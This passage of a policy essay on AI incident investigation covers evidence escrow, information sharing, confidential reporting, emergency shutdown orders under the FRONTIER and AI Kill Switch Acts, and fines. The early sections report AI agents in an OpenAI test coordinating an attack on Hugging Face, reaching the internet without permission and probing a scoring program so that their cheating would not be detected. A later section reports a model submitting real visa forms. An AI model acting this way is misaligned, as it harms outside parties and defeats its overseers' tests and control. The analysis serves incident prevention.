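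The Hugging Face breach would be much harder to reproduce. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the attack depended on about 1,200 of them finding one another. A faithful rerun would need a similar number of agents, running in a sealed copy of OpenAI's network with an imitation Hugging Face to attack.

Small differences in the setup can also change the results. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked its surroundings during the test. With ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but investigators who used the wrong instructions might see almost no misbehaviour and conclude that the model was safe.

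### Testing rival explanations

The two reports of 26 August differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks. METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring program worked. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but were trying to keep the program from disqualifying them for cheating.

If the agents were looking for answers, OpenAI could help prevent similar incidents by keeping the answers off the internet, but if METR is right, that would have made little difference. The table lists these and other possible causes, with tests an investigator could run.

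| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Agents wanted answers | OpenAI's account of their searches | Plant a fake answer file and a fake scoring program in a sealed rerun, and see which the agents pursue |
| Agents wanted to understand the scoring | METR's reading of messages and transcripts | The same |
| Some tasks were impossible | Agents with impossible tasks were usually the ones that looked for a way to cheat | Rerun with only solvable tasks |
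| Training had rewarded cheating | One agent earned a reward by copying a hidden program, and cheating increased during training | Rerun with a version saved before that training |
| Staff misjudged warnings | The tests continued after the June alert and resumed on 7 July | Interviews and internal messages |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, which is why the NTSB lists contributing factors as well as a probable cause. OpenAI calls the breach an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But in May, agents in ordinary training runs had already faced impossible tasks, exchanged notes and reached the internet, which weakens this claim.

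Even with complete records, investigators may not be able to explain a model's behaviour. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can read them the way an investigator can examine a cracked engine blade under a microscope. METR relied heavily on the reasoning that agents wrote down as they worked. This reasoning is valuable evidence, but it can leave out what influenced a model's choice.

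### Who controls the published report

OpenAI had more control over the outside investigation than a company under NTSB investigation would have.

| | NTSB | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The board decides | OpenAI set the dates and topics |
| Access | Subpoenas, inspection and testing | Whatever OpenAI agreed to share |
| Time | Often a year or more | Six days on site |
| Publication | The law requires a public report | OpenAI could remove non-public information |

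METR's private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in the public version, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also praises OpenAI for supplying more data when asked.

METR is unusually open about its worry that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. It says this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Any investigator who needs an invitation will face the same pressure. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, drew attention to what OpenAI had still not disclosed after both reports came out.

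### Custodial escrow of weights and records

Custodial escrow would make investigators less dependent on the company's own copies of the evidence, which it could alter or lose. An AI developer could deposit model weights and logs with a custodian, who would open them only for an accident board or a court. Software customers already use escrow. A supplier deposits its source code with a third party, which releases the code if, for example, the supplier goes bankrupt.

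After the breach, OpenAI kept custody of the affected models itself, moving them to restricted storage and removing the copies that researchers had been using. GovAI recommends that the law specify what data developers must preserve, but none of its seven recommendations is to deposit that data with a third party.

The main objection is security. A second copy of a frontier model's weights gives thieves a second target, and the custodian may be easier to steal from than the developer. Developers also save many versions of a model during training, so a custodian would need a lot of storage to keep them all.

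A cheaper method would leave the weights with the developer and deposit only a digital fingerprint of each important version. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one number in it. Investigators could use the fingerprint to check that the model they received was the one involved in the accident. It would not stop the developer from deleting the model, so the law would still need to require developers to preserve it and penalize them for destroying it. Logs are better candidates for full escrow than weights because they are less dangerous to copy and because agents can tamper with logs.

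### Who should receive the findings

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way of warning TWA's.

AI developers may be in a similar position. In May, one of OpenAI's agents could not open the files it needed for a task, so it tried to break into the software store. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a comparable failure at Anthropic. A model could not load the practice government form it was supposed to complete, so it found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. If OpenAI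 had shared its finding in May, Anthropic might have checked its own tests for broken tasks before August.

Different recipients need different parts of an investigation. A sensible division might look like this:

| Recipient | What it needs | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the affected computers | The accounts and machines the agents entered, immediately | Other victims' details |
| Maker of the flawed software | A full description of the flaw | The developer's training methods |
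| Other AI developers | The warning signs, the training fault and the safeguards that failed | Weights and working attack code |
| The public | What happened, why, and what should change | Flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and most trade secrets |

Security researchers normally tell a software maker about a flaw and publish the details only after the maker has released a fix. OpenAI did this with JFrog, which makes the store's software, and reported the first serious flaw on 6 July, two days before its agents started to exploit a different one.

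The U.S. Code allows the NTSB to disclose trade secrets to other federal agencies, to the relevant committees of Congress and to a court that keeps them confidential. The NTSB may also disclose them to the public when health or safety requires it, but must first let the company comment. An AI board could use much the same rule.

Removing a company's name would hide its identity less well in AI than in aviation, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and competitors could often guess which one had used a particular tool or test. The board could delay publishing some details, or combine several incidents in one bulletin.

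The federal government is still deciding its role. In October, the White House's AI task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents, according to Hoefer. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

### The Frontier Model Forum and antitrust law

The main channel between companies is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the forum's members have signed an agreement to share information about flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The institute found it unclear how members use the agreement in practice. The Frontier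 Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says that managing these risks requires timely warnings to the right people.

The agreement could cover the flaws in the software store and the agents' ability to organise an attack. It is less clear whether a member would have to admit that its training had rewarded cheating. The agreement is voluntary and does not bind companies outside the Forum.

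Competitors who exchange information also have to consider antitrust law. US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause problems. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies an antitrust exemption for such sharing, originally until 2025. The Cato Institute reports that the draft Great American AI Act would have extended the law to 2035 and made sure it covered AI-related threats.

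That exemption would cover OpenAI telling Google about a flaw in the store's software, which is clearly threat information. It might not cover OpenAI explaining how a training method had made a model too persistent, which would also reveal something commercially valuable. A new exemption could cover the causes of accidents and ways of preventing them while excluding prices, customers and release dates.

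Companies could avoid much of the antitrust risk by sending their findings to a public body, which would edit them and pass them on, so the companies would not have to meet. Newcomers would also get the same warnings as the Forum's members. However, the public body would attract hackers because it would hold details of unfixed flaws from every developer.

### Confidential reports and limited immunity

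After the TWA crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a system for pilots to report near misses, but few trusted it because the FAA could also suspend their licences. NASA took over the system in 1976 and now issues safety alerts, publishes a monthly newsletter and keeps a public database of the reports.

The immunity for pilots who promptly report accidental violations is narrow. The FAA can waive the penalty but still find that the pilot broke a rule and record the violation. It does not waive the penalty if the violation involved a crime, an accident or a lack of qualifications, or if the FAA has found that the pilot broke one of its rules in the previous five years.

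An AI version would need to be run by a body that cannot punish the companies involved. CAISI is suitable today because it tests models only by agreement. It would be less suitable if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, which would give it power over how fast developers' models may advance. The task could instead go to an accident board modeled on the NTSB.

The immunity would also have to cover different penalties, because AI engineers have no licence to lose, but their employer could dismiss them or sue them for revealing confidential information. The law would have to stop employers from punishing good-faith reports to the confidential system. Companies would need a separate incentive, such as reduced fines for reporting early. GovAI recommends testing this kind of safe harbour in a pilot scheme. The safe harbour should exclude deliberate violations, as in aviation, and also harm that has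 already occurred, because victims would otherwise lose part of their case.

An OpenAI team saw agents gaining forbidden internet access around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company had been hurt, so the event would have suited a confidential report. It might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI already knew about the behaviour and kept testing. But a report could have given other developers a reason to check their own software stores and allowed an outside expert to ask OpenAI what it planned to do.

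## Emergency orders and penalties

An accident investigation can take months, and a dangerous model may keep running in the meantime. An emergency order lets the government temporarily suspend or restrict a model because of an imminent danger. As of December 2026, no US law provides for emergency orders specifically for AI. Perez points out that state AI laws require companies to report, assess or disclose risks, but don't give anyone the power to halt a running system. When Commerce forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline in June, it had to use export controls.

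### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

The July text before the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. An order could cover all of these or only some uses. It could, for example, keep Heron away from anonymous customers, or allow sales only while a particular safeguard was on. The procedure has seven steps:

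1. Preliminary determination: the secretary concludes, after consulting the under secretary for AI security, that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.
2. Notice: the developer gets a chance to respond and fix the problem. The secretary may skip this step if the danger is too close, but must explain why in writing.
3. Provisional order: the order binds the developer as soon as it receives it, and lapses after 45 days at most. It must state what would end the restrictions and describe any fix that would work.
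4. Hearing: the developer has ten days to ask for one, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The government has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, and must let the developer see the information it relied on.
5. Written finding: the secretary sets out the facts and reasons. If the department has published test methods that bear on the question, the secretary must apply them first.
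6. Final order: this lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that point.
7. Court review: the developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

Suppose the secretary orders Heron off the market on 1 June without warning. If its maker asks for a hearing on 11 June, the last possible day, the decision is due by 11 July. A final order issued that day would run until 9 October. The maker could then sue, and the court would have ten days to set a schedule but no deadline for ruling. The maker could also ask the secretary at any time to lift the order, and would get an answer within 14 days.

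Before a final order, the courts could hear only claims that the law, or the secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, no court would review the evidence. Commerce's restrictions on Fable lasted 18 days, so a similar episode under the FRONTIER Act could end before the hearing decision was due.

The word "imminent" restricts the secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, but the disaster itself, such as the death of more than 50 people, can be a long way off. If testers found that Heron gave real help with a pathogen, the secretary could probably act without evidence that anyone was planning an attack. Repeating a textbook would not count, because the help must go beyond what is publicly available.

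Trahan's November revision may change some of these details. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that she had published a section-by-section summary but no bill text, so the July version is the only one whose exact wording anyone can check.

### The Homeland Security bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. The department would first consult Commerce and intelligence officials. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends in January, but in late November it was still in committee.

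The most useful provision of the bipartisan "kill switch" bill would require companies, even before an emergency, to maintain the ability to shut down their systems, under rules due 90 days after enactment. The FRONTIER Act orders a developer to stop but does not separately require it to build a way to do so. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, calls the lack of such a requirement a gap in current law, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

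Perez offers some evidence for such a duty. He had two language models from different laboratories classify about 1,400 reported cases of harm from AI, and kept 1,213 of them. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, what was missing was usually technical for AI agents and physical harms, and legal or institutional for economic and social harms. The 80% figure is probably too high for AI problems in general, because a system that someone stops early may never cause a reportable harm. The split between technical and legal causes matters more here, because a legal power to halt an agent is of little use if nobody can physically halt it.

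The bill's main weakness is its coverage. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and a company that offers such a system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new model has no revenue from the previous year, so Heron might be exempt in its first months on sale, when people know least about it.

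The bill also covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill might not have covered that breach, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act would handle such cases better because its orders can apply to development and internal use.

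### Restriction, withdrawal and recall in the EU

The EU already has comparable powers. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers copies that customers already have. The two differ little in practice for a model that runs only on its developer's servers. The Commission has been able to use this power since August 2026.

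Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission act where "necessary and appropriate", without a 45-day limit or a renewal every 90 days. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the company and make the company's commitments binding. The article requires an evaluation of the model before the Commission can demand safeguards against a systemic risk, but it does not state the same condition for a recall, which is a harsher measure. A court would still expect the Commission to justify a recall, because EU law requires such measures to be proportionate.

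National authorities handle high-risk systems, such as hiring programs. If an authority finds that one endangers people's rights, it can order the maker to fix, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the maker does nothing, the authority can ban the product in its country and notify the other EU countries. If none of them objects within three months, they must ban it too. Most of the duties on high-risk systems have not taken effect, so authorities have little to enforce yet.

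### Stopping a model safely

A sudden shutdown can itself do harm. If hospitals were using Heron to schedule operations, they would need time to switch to something else. Perez compares shutting down AI agents to shutting down a chemical plant, which operators must do in a set order. A halted agent may leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has sent to other systems, and someone has to cancel each of them.

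When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it let aircraft already in the air fly on to their next planned landing. It lifted the ban 20 months later, after specifying the repairs and training that each airline had to complete. The FRONTIER Act would similarly require each emergency order to include a timetable for compliance and the conditions for ending it. Most rules are less specific. Perez surveyed 40 AI laws and other governance texts and found only seven with binding requirements for stopping a system, and none of those fully explained how to coordinate the stop or when the system could restart.

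### Public weights and models abroad

An emergency order works best on a model that one company runs on its own servers. The order binds the company and its affiliates, not just its computers in the United States, so Heron's maker could cut off every customer within minutes, wherever they live.

If the maker had already published Heron's weights, the order could stop it from hosting the model, updating it or posting new copies, but could not delete the copies on other people's machines. The U.S. House of Representatives text extends an order to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates, their successors, and people who know of the order and act "in concert or participation" with them. It might therefore not bind a stranger who downloaded Heron in May and retrained it in July, even though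 the retrained model would be covered. Congress could close this gap by letting officials send orders directly to the cloud companies that run the copies. Perez's call for emergency powers over AI infrastructure is close to this.

Even that would not reach a computer in someone's basement. An American order could also do little about a Chinese laboratory with no staff or assets in the US, beyond blocking Americans from its online service.

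An order must also name the developer and the model. Hugging Face's security team and software agents stopped the July intrusion without knowing where it came from. Until OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents, the secretary would not have known whom to serve. Emergency powers therefore depend on being able to trace agents, and victims still need their own defences.

### Fines, prison and industry bans

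The FRONTIER Act has two main levels of civil penalty. A developer that breaks the ordinary rules, such as by failing to report an incident or refusing its private verifier access to records, faces up to $1 million per violation per day. Breaching an emergency order costs up to $10 million a day. A person who wilfully breaches an order, or directs someone else to, also faces up to ten years in prison.

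| Text | Status in December 2026 | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California, S.B. 53 | In force | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, prohibited uses | In force | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher for large companies |
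| FRONTIER Act, July text | House bill | $1 million a day, or $10 million a day and ten years in prison for breaching an emergency order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill | $2 million a day for having no kill switch, $20 million a day for defying an order |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | House bill | 20 years in prison and a ten-year ban from the industry for individuals |

A flat fine takes a much larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. A fine of $1 million a day for 30 days would take 60% of the yearly revenue of a developer that earns $50 million, but only 0.06% for one that earns $50 billion. A fine set as a percentage of revenue rises with the company's size, though a well-funded laboratory with no sales would pay only the minimum.

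### Do the fines exceed the profit?

Suppose Heron's maker has $5 billion in annual revenue. It wants to start selling Heron on 1 April, but its risk assessment will not be ready until 1 May. Selling early would bring in an extra $100 million, of which $40 million is profit, but would break the FRONTIER Act, which requires a report on a model's risks when it goes on sale.

The table gives the largest fine for a single 30-day violation under different rules. The last column shows how high the company must estimate its chance of being caught for the expected fine to equal the $40 million profit.

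| Rate | Maximum fine for 30 days | Share of revenue | Chance of being caught needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 0.02% | No chance is high enough |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary violation | $30 million | 0.6% | No chance is high enough |
| EU, 3% of turnover | $150 million | 3% | 27% |
| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order | $300 million | 6% | 13% |
| AI Kill Switch Act, breach of an emergency order | $600 million | 12% | 7% |

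At the ordinary FRONTIER rate, the company still gains $10 million after the penalty, even if officials are certain to catch it and the court imposes the maximum. If it has a 20% chance of being caught, the average cost is $6 million at the ordinary rate, $30 million under the EU rule and $60 million at the emergency rate. Only the emergency rate produces an average cost above the company's $40 million profit. These figures assume that the company keeps its profit, commits only one violation a day and suffers no other loss, such as customers leaving.

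The chance of being caught depends on the offence. If Heron stayed on sale after a shutdown order, officials could confirm it by opening the app, so the company should expect to pay close to the full $300 million. If the order covered only internal use, the company might put its chance of being caught at 5%, which would reduce the expected fine to $15 million. Unannounced inspections and whistleblower protection might then deter more than a higher fine would.

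The profit might also be much larger than one month's sales. If a month's lead over a rival won Heron's maker contracts worth $1 billion in profit, the violation would be profitable even if a $300 million fine were certain. Congress could require companies to give up whatever they earned from the violation and also pay a fine.

Economists since Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime and punishment have argued that a fine should reflect the harm and the chance of escaping punishment, rather than the offender's profit. If selling Heron a month early has a one in a thousand chance of causing $5 billion of damage, the average harm is $5 million. With a 20% chance of being caught, a fine of $25 million would make the company take that harm fully into account. The FRONTIER Act's $30 million is enough by that standard, but the fine would have to exceed $200 million to make early release unprofitable.

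The first standard suits a risk that someone can estimate, such as the chance that a known software fault will corrupt customers' files. It suits Heron's early release badly, because the missing assessment was meant to measure the risk. A company should not be able to avoid such an assessment by paying a penalty, and the ordinary rate in the FRONTIER Act is too low to prevent this, at least for the largest developers.

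Prison sentences and industry bans differ from fines because a company cannot take them on for its staff. Suppose an engineer earns $1 million a year at a frontier laboratory and could earn $200,000 elsewhere. A ten-year ban would cost her $8 million in pay, or $1.6 million on average if she had a 20% chance of being caught. Few bonuses would make up for that. But prosecutors have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and they may find it hard to show that any one person acted wilfully in a large company, where dozens of people may share a decision.

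### Jury trials after SEC v. Jarkesy

A US regulator cannot always impose a fine without going to court. The Securities and Exchange Commission used to try some fraud cases before its own judges, and it fined the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy $300,000 this way. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had a right to a jury trial, because the fine was meant to punish and the charge closely resembled fraud, which ordinary courts have tried for centuries.

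An AI regulator that fined Heron's maker for lying about its test results would face the same objection. Its position would be stronger if it fined the company for breaching a new technical duty created by Congress. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977) the Court let a federal agency impose fines for breaches of workplace safety rules without a jury. In *Jarkesy* the Court did not overrule that decision but read it narrowly, so a regulator that relied on it would be taking a risk.

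The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by requiring the Attorney General, or a participating state attorney general for ordinary violations, to sue in court. Under *Tull v. United States* (1987), a jury in such a case decides whether the company broke the law, but a judge can set the penalty. If the case concerned an emergency order, the jury would decide only whether the company obeyed it, because the bill bars challenges to the validity of a final order in a penalty case.

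The AI Kill Switch Act may be more exposed to a challenge under *Jarkesy*. Roll Call reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security charge companies the daily penalties. If the department could do so without going to court, companies would probably cite the ruling. *Jarkesy* does not prevent an agency from ordering a shutdown, because a shutdown order is not a fine. It also does not bind the states, because the constitutional right to a jury in civil cases applies only in federal court.

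Fines take longer to impose when the regulator has to go to court, and a case could easily continue after the model involved is no longer in use. This delay is acceptable, though, if the emergency order has already removed the danger.

### Political misuse

A president who could shut down a company's main product within hours might use that power to punish a developer for opposing him, favour its rival or extract a concession. The June directive gave developers some reason to worry about this because, as Perez notes, the government disclosed no specific national-security finding.

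Supporters of emergency orders can argue that the FRONTIER Act would provide the kind of statutory process that Anthropic asked for in June. The secretary would have to write down reasons, send Congress every order within three days and bear the burden of proof at a hearing. Each order would expire unless the secretary justified it again, and a second provisional order would require materially different facts. Rep. Lori Trahan's office adds that the Act would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The process would be an improvement on June, when nobody outside the government could see the legal reasoning.

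Deadlines and court review would contain the worst abuses, but they leave several openings:

- The secretary chooses the officer who runs the hearing and makes the final decision, so the first outsider to judge the evidence is a court, perhaps six weeks later.
- The court may overturn a final order only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. Judges often defer to agencies on technical questions under this test.
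- The secretary must publish final orders but not provisional ones, so the public might not learn why a model had disappeared.
- The bill's exclusive procedure applies only to actions based on an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could give another reason, such as espionage, and use export controls again.

A developer that believed an order was punishment for its political views might also have to wait to sue. The bill allows early lawsuits over whether the law or the secretary's authority is constitutional, but it is unclear whether that covers a claim that a particular order was retaliation.

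The simplest remedy would be for Congress to let a developer ask a court to review a provisional order after 14 days, with the order staying in force during the case. Federal restraining orders issued without hearing the other side have a similar limit. They normally last no more than 14 days, and the judge can extend them once for the same period. Dangerous models would stay off the market, and an official acting in bad faith would have to explain the evidence to a judge after two weeks instead of six.

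Existing safety laws give Congress two models for emergency orders. Federal workplace inspectors who find an imminent danger cannot close a site themselves, so the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency can issue its own order for up to 60 days, but only if going to court first is impractical. AI emergencies could move faster than a court, which favours the second approach, but most restrictions on a model could wait until a judge has read the evidence.

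Informal pressure is harder to control than a formal order. A secretary who could issue orders backed by fines of $10 million a day might need only a phone call to get a company to delay a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 in June. There would then be no formal order to publish or renew. The bill is worded broadly enough to cover any official action that effectively limits a model, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill may not want to sue.

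Officials can also fail to use an emergency power when they should. China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, and European regulators followed on 12 March. The US, where Boeing builds the aircraft, waited until 13 March. The Commerce Department, which promotes American business, might be just as slow to stop an American AI model. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the secretary of commerce could issue the emergency order.
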